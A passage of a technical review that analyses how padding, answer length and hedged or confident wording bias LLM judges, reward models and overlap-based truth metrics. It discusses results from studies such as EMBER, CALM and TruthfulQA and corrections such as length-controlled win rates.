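| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | +2 | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 |

Padding either answer made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose it, but made all five 2026 LLM judges less likely to. The effect on those five shows mainly when the better answer is padded, because they almost never chose the worse one even without padding. After subtracting the verdicts that changed when the same comparison was repeated, padding the better answer changed 10 to 19 of every 100 verdicts, which counts as a bias for all five. This happened even though CALM's prompt tells judges to disregard length.

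Most of the typed decision models reacted less to padding. Jev, Kev and D1 showed a confirmed bias against padding on the better answer, while Clef Flash favoured padded answers in both positions. Padding changed only 2 of 100 Perplexity Decider verdicts beyond chance, but it lowered the average probability of the better answer by 0.06.

Penalizing the padding may be reasonable in this preference test, because both answers are correct and the padding makes the better one less clear. The padding also added a statement of confidence as well as length, since the padded solution ends with the words "it can be firmly concluded that the pen costs exactly $1".

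The expansion test in *Judging the Judges* also measures preference, but it compares each answer with an expanded version of itself, so the two start out equal in quality. The answers averaged 64 words before expansion and 178 after. The score is the share of the 50 pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, choosing the longer answer in 22 more pairs than the shorter one. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, choosing the shorter answer in 6 more pairs than the longer one. A difference of 6 pairs out of 50 could well be chance, so the evidence that Llama favours longer answers is much stronger than the evidence that Claude favours shorter ones.

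An earlier version of this analysis used each answer's position in the pair to identify the longer one. This was wrong for 16 of the 50 pairs, in which the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. The published scores use the actual lengths. A tester who asks a model to lengthen a text should count the words afterwards.

Three of these five judges clearly preferred longer answers, whereas all five 2026 judges in the CALM tests penalized padding. The difference may come from newer models, since *Judging the Judges* ran its experiments between April and June 2025, but the padding, prompts and competing answers also differed. Both studies tested GPT-4o, which was close to neutral in each.

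In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) padded answers with a fixed, generic string, so the added words did not vary. The answers came from LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which the worse answer often has superficial appeal. They report a length bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. This, too, is a preference test, and it is hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues do not define the statistic or say which answer they padded. If 0.547 is a flip rate, it is about what a judge choosing at random would produce. Qwen3-1.7B was right on only 46% of the original pairs and changed 32% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, so it may have been unstable in general. The MiniMax judges changed 12% to 15% of their verdicts after a swap, which is about the same share as after padding if 0.13 is also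 a flip rate.

A user can't predict from these results whether a given LLM judge will favour long answers or short ones.

### Reward models on right and wrong answers

A reward model gives each response a single score, which developers use to train language models or to pick the best of several answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, where every answer is right or wrong. They had Llama-3.1-8B attempt each problem 100 times, then kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then wrote a longer version of the correct solution, averaging 477 words.

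They counted how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. Unlike the padding tests above, this test measures correctness. A reward model scores each answer separately, and the incorrect solution was the same in both comparisons, so any change in the result comes from lengthening the correct solution. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Reward model | Original correct solution | Lengthened correct solution |
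|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when their lengths were similar. Its accuracy reached 83.7% when the correct solution was much longer, so a benchmark whose correct answers tend to be long would overstate its ability. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was longer. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the incorrect solution higher in 19% of cases before the correct one was lengthened and in 44% afterward. Fein and colleagues note that developers trained the newer models on data curated to remove a preference for long answers, and conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

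The experiment included longer versions of correct solutions only, so it doesn't show how often a longer wrong answer would win. The longer solutions may also contain new mistakes, because a fairly small model wrote them and was told to add explanation and context. If they do, a lower score would be partly deserved.

### Formulas that depend on length

Some metrics grade an answer by the words it shares with a short reference answer. ROUGE-L, one of the most common, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. If m is the number of words in that series, a the number in the answer and r the number in the reference, then

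precision = m / a

recall = m / r

F1 = 2m / (a + r)

The answer's length is in the denominator of F1, so every added word that doesn't match the reference lowers the score. The table shows this effect for the question "What is the capital of France?" with the reference "Paris" and a passing threshold of 0.5.

| Answer | F1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1.00 | Correct |
| The capital is Paris | 0.40 | Incorrect |
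| The capital of France is Paris | 0.29 | Incorrect |
| Not Paris | 0.67 | Correct |

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies that applied the threshold of 0.5 to ROUGE-L. It also compares such metrics with human grades for 450 answers to short factual questions. Four people graded each answer. At a threshold of 0.5, agreement between ROUGE-L F1 and the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised it to about 0.46. An LLM judge that compared each answer with the reference reached 0.80 to 0.85, close to the annotators' agreement with one another.

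Longer answers were less likely to pass under ROUGE-L F1 (rank correlation −0.5 at the usual threshold) and BERTScore (−0.7), which compares embeddings instead of exact words. For the LLM judge, the correlation with length was about zero. But the answers were only up to about 250 characters long, so this result may not hold for long responses. GPT-judge, for example, tended to mark longer answers false.

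Using only recall removes the answer's length from the formula, and Santilli and colleagues found no correlation between ROUGE-L recall and length. But recall doesn't penalise anything an answer adds. If the reference answer is "Paris", both "Paris, London or Rome" and "Not Paris" get a perfect score. Recall's agreement with the annotators was 0.71 to 0.75, well above F1's but below the LLM judge's.

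Metrics such as FActScore and VeriScore, which check claims one at a time, don't lose points for extra words. Their precision instead depends on which claims the extra words contain. If an answer makes n claims and s of them are supported, adding k true claims changes the score from s/n to

(s + k) / (n + k)

The table applies this to an answer with ten claims, of which four are false.

| Answer | True claims | False claims | Precision |
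|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Ten trivial truths added | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Thirty trivial truths added | 36 | 4 | 0.90 |
| Each true claim repeated once | 12 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Every claim repeated once | 12 | 8 | 0.60 |
| One safe claim only | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The second, third and fourth answers still contain the four false claims, and a reader who relies on one of those claims is no better off. The metric judges every claim correctly, and 0.80 is right as a description of the average claim. But it is too high as a guide to how far to trust what the answer says about its subject. The empty phrases in Ramprasad and Wallace's test raised some scores through the same kind of averaging.

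Merging duplicate claims before counting would bring the fourth answer back to 0.60, but it would not remove trivial truths. Removing those would require another judgment, about which claims help answer the question, and that judgment could also depend on wording. Adding a measure of coverage stops a single safe claim from getting the top score, but it further rewards adding claims, as in the answer about Leon Wildes. Reporting the number of false claims next to the precision is simpler, because true filler can't lower that number.

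### When two length-biased scores agree

A shared dependence on length can make two poor scores look as if they confirm each other. This happens in research on uncertainty, where the aim is to detect false answers from a language model's own probabilities. One simple uncertainty score for an answer of L tokens is

g = −(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to one token. Every factor is below 1, so each additional token makes the product smaller and the answer appear more uncertain. With a probability of 0.9 per token, the product is 0.59 for five tokens and 0.12 for twenty.

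Researchers usually judge an uncertainty score by its AUC for separating correct answers from incorrect ones, since correct answers should have lower uncertainty. To label thousands of answers as correct or incorrect, they use a truth metric.

Suppose that 50 of 100 correct answers are short and 50 are long, and that the same holds for 100 incorrect answers. Length is then unrelated to truth, and using it as the uncertainty score gives an AUC of 0.5. Now suppose that the metric wrongly marks the 50 long correct answers as incorrect. It labels 50 answers correct, all of them short, and 150 incorrect, 100 of them long. A random answer labeled correct is now shorter than a random answer labeled incorrect in two-thirds of cases and equally long in the rest. With ties counted as half, the AUC rises to 0.83, so length appears to detect errors well even though it is unrelated to truth.

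If the metric had marked 50 correct answers wrong at random, the AUC would have stayed at 0.5. Santilli and colleagues prove more generally that errors independent of the uncertainty scores do not systematically favour any method, and at worst pull every AUC towards 0.5. Errors correlated with the scores change the ranking of the methods.

The effect appeared in an experiment with eight uncertainty methods, four language models and four datasets. Counting tokens or characters detected errors about as well as some of the real methods when word overlap or embedding similarity was used to mark answers as correct, but these counts ranked last when LLM judges marked the answers. The product of probabilities also changed rank sharply from one metric to another, and its correlation with length was about 0.9 in absolute value.

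A researcher can also make the opposite mistake, taking a truth metric's strong agreement with an uncertainty score as evidence for the metric when both largely measure length. Padding the answers and recomputing each score separately would reveal the problem, because both scores would change. Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary or writing style could cause the same problem when an LLM judge grades answers that include a stated confidence. Those features would be harder to notice than length.

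### More claims, more errors

Part of the relation between length and truth scores reflects real differences in accuracy. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), about 94.5% of claims in model-written biographies were correct when the model had to write 100 words, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at around 500. For longer descriptions of facts, the share fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. The paper's term for this pattern is "length bias", but the longer biographies were in fact less accurate, so a metric that gave them a lower score would be correct.

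The number of false claims grows much faster than the error rate. If the biographies contain about as many claims per word at both lengths, the 500-word version has five times as many claims as the 100-word version, and 9.5% of them are wrong instead of 5.5%. The longer version therefore contains between eight and nine times as many false claims.

How strongly a score should fall with length depends on what it measures. Suppose each claim in an answer independently has a 95% chance of being true. The expected precision is then 0.95 at any length, but the chance that the answer contains no errors is 0.95 raised to the number of claims, which is 60% for ten claims and 8% for fifty. A metric that marks an answer false if it contains any error should therefore reject most long answers, even when each claim is just as likely to be true as in a short one.

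A correlation between length and score is weak evidence of bias, because even a perfect metric would show one wherever longer answers contain more errors. A metric without one might be failing to detect the extra errors. Padding tests avoid this problem by lengthening an answer without adding claims, provided that people have checked the padding.

### Correcting for length

One remedy leaves the judge alone and adjusts the results with a regression. *Judging the Judges* credits Dubois and colleagues with introducing length-controlled win rates in 2024 as a correction after judging. They developed the method for AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a judge compares a system's answers with those of a reference system. In its simplest form, such a regression fits

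log odds that the judge prefers the system = a + b × (difference in length)

and then reports the win rate that the equation predicts for a difference of zero. Suppose that a system's answers are 100 words longer than the reference answers and win 60% of comparisons, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the regression finds that 100 extra words multiply the odds by 1.5, the corrected odds are 1 to 1 and the win rate falls to 50%.

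The coefficient b captures everything that tends to come with length, including errors. If long answers contain more false claims and the judge correctly marks them down, the regression attributes the loss to length and adds the lost points back. For the biographies above, this could make a model that writes 500 words look as accurate per claim as one that writes 100. The regression also corrects only the overall comparison of systems, so it doesn't change an individual verdict in which the judge accepted a padded falsehood.

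A correction based on pooled data can also leave a bias toward longer answers within each prompt. Some prompts call for longer answers than others, so reward and length can be uncorrelated across a dataset even if the reward model scores the longer answer higher on every prompt. Fein and colleagues make this point about corrections that model the relation between length and reward across all prompts. The relation within each prompt matters for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward.

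Their own remedy changes the reward model's activations. They record the activations h at the last token in the final layer, average them over lengthened and over original solutions, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p that separates long solutions from short ones. They then remove the part of every activation that lies along p:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

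The effect is easiest to see when the reward is a weighted sum of the activations, w · h. It then becomes

w · h′ = w · h − (p · h)(w · p)

The subtracted term is large only if the answer's activations lie far along the length direction and the reward depends on that direction. Its sign adjusts, so the same subtraction can correct a model that rewards length or one that penalizes it. The table shows the percentage-point difference in accuracy between lengthened and original correct solutions.

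| Reward model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 |

The method nearly closed the gap for DeBERTa and reduced it by about three-quarters for three of the other models, but it did little for Skywork-Llama-8B. Accuracy on the original solutions changed by less than one point for the four newer models. DeBERTa's accuracy ended up at about 46% with either version, because removing its preference for length did not make it able to recognise correct solutions.

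On RewardBench2, a general benchmark for reward models, average accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues had decided to accept any loss shown to be smaller than 5 points, a generous tolerance given that about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard. They also had each reward model choose among 64 solutions to new GSM8K problems. The average absolute correlation between reward and length within a problem fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen solutions rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length had therefore lowered these models' accuracy only slightly in ordinary selection, where the candidates differ less in length than in the constructed test.

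The direction also depends on the data used to find it. New directions were calculated for open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, rather than reused from mathematics. The lengthened solutions had more explanation as well as more words, so p may represent some of both. Removing p could then discard useful information when a fuller explanation is a sign of a better answer.

Users of commercial judges can't edit activations, so they have to rely on prompts and on combining verdicts. *Judging the Judges* compared nine such strategies. One is to ask the judge to analyse the answers step by step. A combined strategy adds a rubric of five criteria and runs the judge twice with the answers swapped, recording a tie if the verdicts differ. The table shows the preference for the longer answer in the 50 expansion pairs.

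| Judge | Minimal prompt | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for length fell, and only under the combined strategy. GPT-4o went from neutral to a clear preference for longer answers. Many of the other changes are only a few pairs out of 50, but most are towards longer answers, even though recording disagreements as ties should move the combined scores closer to zero. One possible cause is that a judge prompted for a careful analysis identifies more strengths in a longer answer. The rubric may add to this effect because its criteria include completeness and depth of reasoning.

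Yet the combined strategy improved agreement with human preferences on the benchmark MT-Bench, from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge's ratings can therefore match human preferences more closely while becoming more favourable to filler. The two changes may even tend to occur together if people also tend to like longer answers. A padding test is still needed, even when a judge agrees well with human preferences.

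On 200 LLMBar pairs in which one answer is clearly better, step-by-step analysis raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0% and gave smaller gains for GPT-4o and Llama. The combined strategy lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 65.3% and Llama's from 66.5% to 53.5%. Its tie rule lowers accuracy on such pairs because a tie is always wrong. Of these two strategies, step-by-step analysis therefore looks more suitable for questions with a definite right answer, though it does not eliminate length bias.

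Any correction to a truth metric needs both a padding test, which adds filler to an answer, and a sensitivity test, which adds a false claim of the same length instead. A correction that passes only the padding test may have stopped the metric from detecting real errors in long answers.

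## Does stated confidence change the verdict, and should it?

A few words of hedging can affect a verdict more than a passage of padding. In CALM's preference tests, padding barely changed GPT-4o's choices. But when experimenters added hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" to correct answers, GPT-4o rejected about a fifth of the answers after accepting them without the hedges.

The result on hedges comes from EMBER, the benchmark in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, which tested five judge models from 2024. Unlike most tests of tone, citations and padding, one part of EMBER has the judges grade each answer on its own for correctness. It contains 2,000 answers to factual questions, half from GPT-4 and half from Bing's chatbot, with human labels for whether each is correct. GPT-4o wrote two more versions of every answer, one with a hedge and one with a strengthener, which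 is an expression of certainty such as "I am confident that". The experimenters used the 20 hedges and 20 strengtheners that language models produce most often, in roughly the same proportions as the models do. They checked the rewrites by hand and edited about 2% of them.

Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the answer being tested, and replied "Yes" or "No" to whether it was correct. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's answers that each judge marked correct. A perfect judge would score 100 in the first three columns and 0 in the last three.

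| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, strengthener | Correct, hedge | Incorrect, plain | Incorrect, strengthener | Incorrect, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 38.4 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 26.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 16.7 | 11.4 |

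All five judges accepted fewer answers when the answers were hedged, whether they were right or wrong. Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the hedged correct answers. It also rejected far more of the incorrect answers than it did without the hedge, but only because it was rejecting hedged answers in general.

These figures include verdicts that would have changed on plain repetition, but that noise can't explain the largest effects. When GPT-4o graded the correct answers, the hedge changed 19.4% of its verdicts from right to wrong and only 0.4% from wrong to right. The strengtheners are a rough control for the effect of adding words. They lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of correct answers by 1.5 points, while the hedges lowered it by 19.0, so most of the hedges' effect comes from the uncertainty they express.

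The paper's separate results for its two question sets show that GPT-4-Turbo mildly penalised hedged answers, as the other judges did. When the two sets are combined, its accuracy on correct answers falls from 91.7% to 88.5% with a hedge. The paper instead describes GPT-4-Turbo as an exception that favoured hedged answers, and its main results show accuracy on correct answers rising from 86.5% to 88.5%. The main results seem to have swapped the figures for correct and incorrect answers, so the table above uses the separate ones.

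The paper also concludes that larger models are more robust. This holds for the two Llama models, but GPT-4o lost 19 points while Llama-3-70B lost 3. The size of the effect also depends on which answers are being judged. On correct answers from Bing's chatbot, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by only 6.6 points (from 88.9% to 82.3%), while Llama-3-8B's fell by 25.8.

### Hedges in pairs of answers

The other part of EMBER has 823 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response to an instruction. Each judge had to pick the correct one, and the experimenters averaged the results over both orders of the responses. The table shows the percentage of correct picks for each judge.

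| Judge | Both plain | Hedge on correct | Hedge on incorrect | Strengthener on correct | Strengthener on incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 46.8 | 94.1 | 67.4 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5 | 72.0 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 90.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3 | 58.0 | 90.4 | 70.4 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 92.9 | 86.3 | 94.9 | 89.8 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 88.3 | 96.2 | 90.9 | 95.1 |

Every judge was less likely to choose a response with a hedge. They were also somewhat less likely to choose one with a strengthener, so they weren't rewarding claims of certainty. They preferred a plain statement, which already sounds confident.

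How a judge treats hedging in pairs is a poor guide to how it treats hedging in single answers. When the correct answer was hedged, GPT-4o lost 5.0 points in pairs and 19.0 when it graded GPT-4's answers one at a time. Llama-3-70B lost 16.5 points in pairs and 3.0 on single answers. GPT-4o may treat some hedged answers as failures to answer, which would lead it to reject them on their own but still prefer them to a wrong answer.

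The most dramatic result in the paper also comes from pairwise comparisons. Llama-3-70B compared the outputs of a stronger and a weaker GPT model and chose the stronger one 58.6% of the time. When the stronger model's outputs contained hedges, this fell to 22.8%. Both outputs could be right, or both wrong, so a hedge could often decide between equally accurate answers. The 36-point fall shows how much hedges can lower a model's ranking, but it greatly overstates how often this judge would call a correct answer incorrect.

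### Assertive rewriting

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested the opposite change. They took pairs of summaries that a language model had made by paraphrasing the same content twice, and rewrote one summary in each pair in a more assertive tone without changing its facts. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then judged which summary was "better overall". With a simple prompt, the share of verdicts for the assertive summary rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. When the prompt asked the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, the share rose by 8 to 14 points.

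This is a preference test between two summaries with the same content, so it doesn't show that assertive wording makes a judge accept a falsehood. Tapwal and colleagues also report no confidence intervals, and a rise of 4 points may be sampling noise.

The direction seems to conflict with the slight penalty for strengtheners in EMBER, but the two rewrites differ. A judge may mark down an answer with an added phrase such as "Confidence level: high" because the phrase is clumsy. Rewriting a whole summary to sound assertive probably removes hedges. If so, both results are consistent with judges preferring unhedged text.

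A third prompt worked much better. The judge first wrote notes on each summary, with quotations as evidence, and then scored the summaries from those notes alone, without being able to change them. The shift towards the assertive summary fell to between 0 and 2 points. But the judges also declared a tie in 82% to 94% of comparisons between equivalent summaries, compared with almost none under the simple prompt. Ties are the right answer when the summaries are equivalent, but they leave few verdicts for a confident tone to change. A harder test would make the assertive summary factually worse and check whether the judge noticed.

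This test is from 2026, but its judges include small models from earlier generations (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B), so it doesn't show whether recent frontier models still penalise hedges. Other biases are a poor guide because they haven't all changed in the same way. Judges in 2026 were still sensitive to emotional tone, but the early preference for padding had reversed. EMBER's data and code are public, so it would be simple to run the same answers through current models. Until someone does, its figures are best treated as results for 2024 models.

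### How people respond to confident wording

Human graders in the EMBER study hardly reacted to stated confidence. Three groups of three people graded the same 100 answers, with each group seeing only one version. Their accuracy was 87.3% on the plain answers, 87.3% with strengtheners and 87.0% with hedges. Hedges lowered GPT-4o's grading accuracy by about 10 points over all 2,000 answers, correct and incorrect. The human sample is too small to rule out a drop of two or three points, but an effect as large as GPT-4o's would probably have shown.

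Two other experiments found that confident wording does affect people. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who checked the outputs for errors. Hosking and colleagues then checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of outputs with a factual error, excluding refusals.

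| Instruction to the model | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The crowdworkers reported errors less than a third as often in the assertive outputs as in the cautious ones, although by the researchers' count the assertive outputs contained errors about twice as often. The crowdworkers' instructions had told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

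The models wrote new outputs for each instruction instead of rewording existing ones, so this was not an invariance test. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and the errors in the assertive outputs may have been harder to find. The researchers designed the experiment, so their own labels could be biased too. Still, differences in the outputs would have to be very large to explain a gap this wide.

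Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) controlled the content more tightly in *Critical or Compliant?*. Each of 800 people read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgment about an image and a short text. Some explanations were sound, and others left out a step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail. The experimenters changed individual words to make the tone hedged ("might", "seems"), neutral ("likely") or confident ("definitely", "without doubt"), then asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones.

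These percentages appear to include the sound explanations, so part of the fall could come from fewer false alarms. Confident wording seems to have made people report fewer errors, but it may not have made them worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed. Moral judgments also differ from factual questions, where a grader can look up the answer. But participants' ratings of agreement and trust hardly changed with tone, which suggests that asking graders how much they trust an answer wouldn't reveal the effect.

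The human results may differ because only EMBER's graders had an answer key. They just had to decide whether an answer matched the reference, so they had little reason to consider how confident it sounded. The people in the other two experiments had to find errors for themselves. A metric trained on labels from graders without a key could learn to accept confident falsehoods. EMBER's LLM judges had the key but still rejected hedged truths, which also favors answers that sound sure.

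### Does a hedge change the claim?

Whether the LLM judges made a mistake depends on whether hedging an answer affects its correctness. EMBER assumes that a hedge expresses uncertainty and leaves correctness unchanged. Someone who asks when Congress adopted the Declaration of Independence and hears "I'm not sure, but it was 4 July 1776" has received the right date. On this view, the verdict should not change, and a metric that lowers it rewards models for hiding their doubts.

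The opposing view is that "P" and "possibly P" are different claims. "It was 5 August" is false, but "it could have been 5 August" may correctly report that the speaker can't rule that date out. A metric of honest assertion should also distinguish a speaker who is certain of a falsehood from one who offers it as a guess, because the first misleads the listener more.

The hedging phrases in EMBER have quite different meanings, though both sides tend to treat hedges as alike. The table groups the phrases and gives each group's share of the added hedges.

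| Kind of phrase | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's lack of certainty | "I'm not sure", "I cannot say for certain" | 54% |
| Refusal | "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" | 15% |
| Possibility | "It is possible", "It could be" | 14% |
| Unclear or inexact facts | "It is not clear", "Not be entirely accurate" | 11% |
| Doubt that the claim is true | "Seems unlikely" | 7% |

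"I'm not sure, but it was 4 July" still gives an answer. "I don't know, but it was 4 July" contradicts itself, and a judge could reasonably treat it as an answer or as a refusal to answer. "It seems unlikely that it was 4 July" denies the correct date, so a judge should mark it wrong. The number of rewrites with these problems depends on how GPT-4o worked the phrase into each sentence, and the human check should have removed the worst cases.

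Refusals and expressions of doubt together make up about 21% of the hedges. If a judge rejected every correct answer containing one and ignored all other hedges, its acceptance rate would fall by roughly 20 points, close to GPT-4o's 19. These phrases could account for much of GPT-4o's result on GPT-4's answers. They can't explain Llama-3-8B's fall of 47 points, and make it harder to understand why GPT-4o fell only 6.6 points on Bing's answers. Reporting the results separately for each phrase would show how much of the effect comes from ordinary uncertainty.

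Refusals and hedges also occur together. When Hosking and colleagues instructed models to sound uncertain, the share of outputs that were refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. A metric therefore needs a rule for scoring both.

### TruthfulQA's rule

For TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues defined an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting a false statement, so a refusal is truthful even if the model could have given the right answer. Human evaluators assigned each answer one of 13 labels, each with a fixed truth score, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as true. They scored informativeness separately so that a model could not do well overall by refusing everything. The table shows the scores for questions that have an answer.

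| Answer | Truth score | Verdict | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truth | 1.0 | True | 1.0 |
| Hedged truth | 0.8 | True | 0.7 |
| "I have no comment" | 1.0 | True | 0.1 |
| Hedged falsehood | 0.2 | False | 0.7 |
| Plain falsehood | 0.0 | False | 1.0 |

Hedging an answer changes its score but never its verdict. For example, "I'm not sure of the exact percentage, but I think it's around 10%" is still a false answer to the question of how much of their brain people use. Replacing a false answer with a refusal, however, changes the verdict from false to true.

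The scores also determine when hedging pays. If an answer has probability p of being true, its expected truth score is

plain answer: p

hedged answer: 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

Hedging raises the expected truth score only if p, the probability that the full answer is true, is below 0.5. A refusal always scores 1.0, so it never scores worse than an answer on truth alone. Lin and colleagues also report the product of truth and informativeness, which has an expected value of p for a full answer, 0.14 + 0.42p for a hedged answer and 0.1 for a refusal. On this measure, hedging raises the expected score only if p is below about 0.24, and a refusal never scores better than a hedged answer.

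GPT-3's results show why the second score matters. When the prompt instructed the largest model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, the share of truthful answers rose from 20% to 58%, but the share that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18% to 21%.

By this rule, GPT-judge's habit of marking qualified answers false is an error whenever the answer is a hedged truth.

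### Four cases under three criteria

Much of the disagreement disappears once the tester states whether the metric should measure the truth of the proposition, the truth of what the speaker asserted, or how well the stated confidence fits the facts.

Fit can be measured with the Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts. If c is the stated confidence as a probability, and t is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, then

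penalty = (c − t)²

The table applies the three criteria to claims about the Declaration, assuming that "I am certain" means 95% confidence and "it could have been" means 60%.

| Claim | Proposition | Assertion | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am certain that it was 4 July." | True | True | 0.00 |
| "It could have been 4 July." | True | True | 0.16 |
| "It could have been 5 August." | False | True, if it claims only a possibility | 0.36 |
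| "I am certain that it was 5 August." | False | False | 0.90 |

A metric for the truth of the proposition must give the same verdict with and without the hedge, whether the claim is true or false. EMBER uses this criterion, which is natural there because the reference answer contains only the date.

If a metric judges whether an assertion is true, hedging a true claim must not change the verdict, because weakening a true claim cannot make it false. Hedging a false claim may change the verdict from "false" to "true", depending on the hedge. When the date is wrong, "I'm not sure, but it was 5 August" is still false, but "It could have been 5 August" claims only a possibility. TruthfulQA is stricter and counts any hedged falsehood as false, including "It could have been 5 August".

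For confidence, the score must change, and in opposite directions. Hedging makes the penalty worse for a true claim (from 0.00 to 0.16) and better for a false one (from 0.90 to 0.36). A speaker who gives a claim probability p can expect a penalty of

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

This is lowest when c = p, so the speaker does best by stating exactly the confidence he has. Calibration is a property of many claims together, not of a single claim. For example, 60% of the claims that a calibrated speaker makes with 60% confidence turn out to be true.

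EMBER's judges were more likely to reject an answer, true or false, when it was hedged, and none of these criteria justifies that pattern. If the metric measures the proposition or the assertion, rejecting a hedged truth is wrong unless the hedge withdraws or denies the answer. If the metric measures confidence, a hedged truth should score lower than a plain one, but a hedged falsehood should score higher, and the judges were more likely to reject it. A hedge often does change an answer's meaning, but that does not justify these verdicts.

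A judge without a reference answer has more reason to let stated confidence affect its verdict. If speakers hedge mainly when they are likely to be wrong, a hedge is evidence that the claim is false, and a judge that can't check the claim could reasonably lower its estimate that the claim is true. But this evidence is only as good as the speaker's calibration. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the cautious outputs contained fewer errors, so treating caution as a sign of error would have been wrong. A developer could also raise a model's score on a metric that penalizes hedges by removing them all from the model's answers, without making any answer more accurate.

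### Prompts and separate scores

EMBER tested two changes to the prompt, both with Llama-3-70B only. One added the warning "The epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving", where epistemic markers are hedges and strengtheners. The other asked the judge to reason step by step. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the judge lost when a correct answer carried a hedge.

| Prompt | GPT-4's answers, graded singly | Pairs |
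|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.0 | 16.5 |
| Warning | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| Step by step | 13.6 | 7.7 |

The paper reports that both prompting methods improved robustness, which is true for pairs of answers, where step-by-step reasoning halved the loss. But on single correct answers both methods increased the loss, and step-by-step reasoning more than quadrupled it. A judge that reasons about a single hedged answer may conclude that the hedge is a failure to answer, whereas the same reasoning about a pair can expose the error in the other answer.

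The warning may have failed because it is ambiguous. A judge told that hedges "may be deceiving" could ignore them, or could become more suspicious of any answer that has one. A clearer prompt would tell the judge to decide whether the answer matches the reference and to disregard how sure the speaker claims to be.

A metric can preserve information about stated confidence by reporting separately whether the proposition is true and how confidently the speaker stated it. Refusals would need their own label, as in TruthfulQA. Users who care only about accuracy could use the truth verdict, and those who care about calibration could combine both results over many answers.

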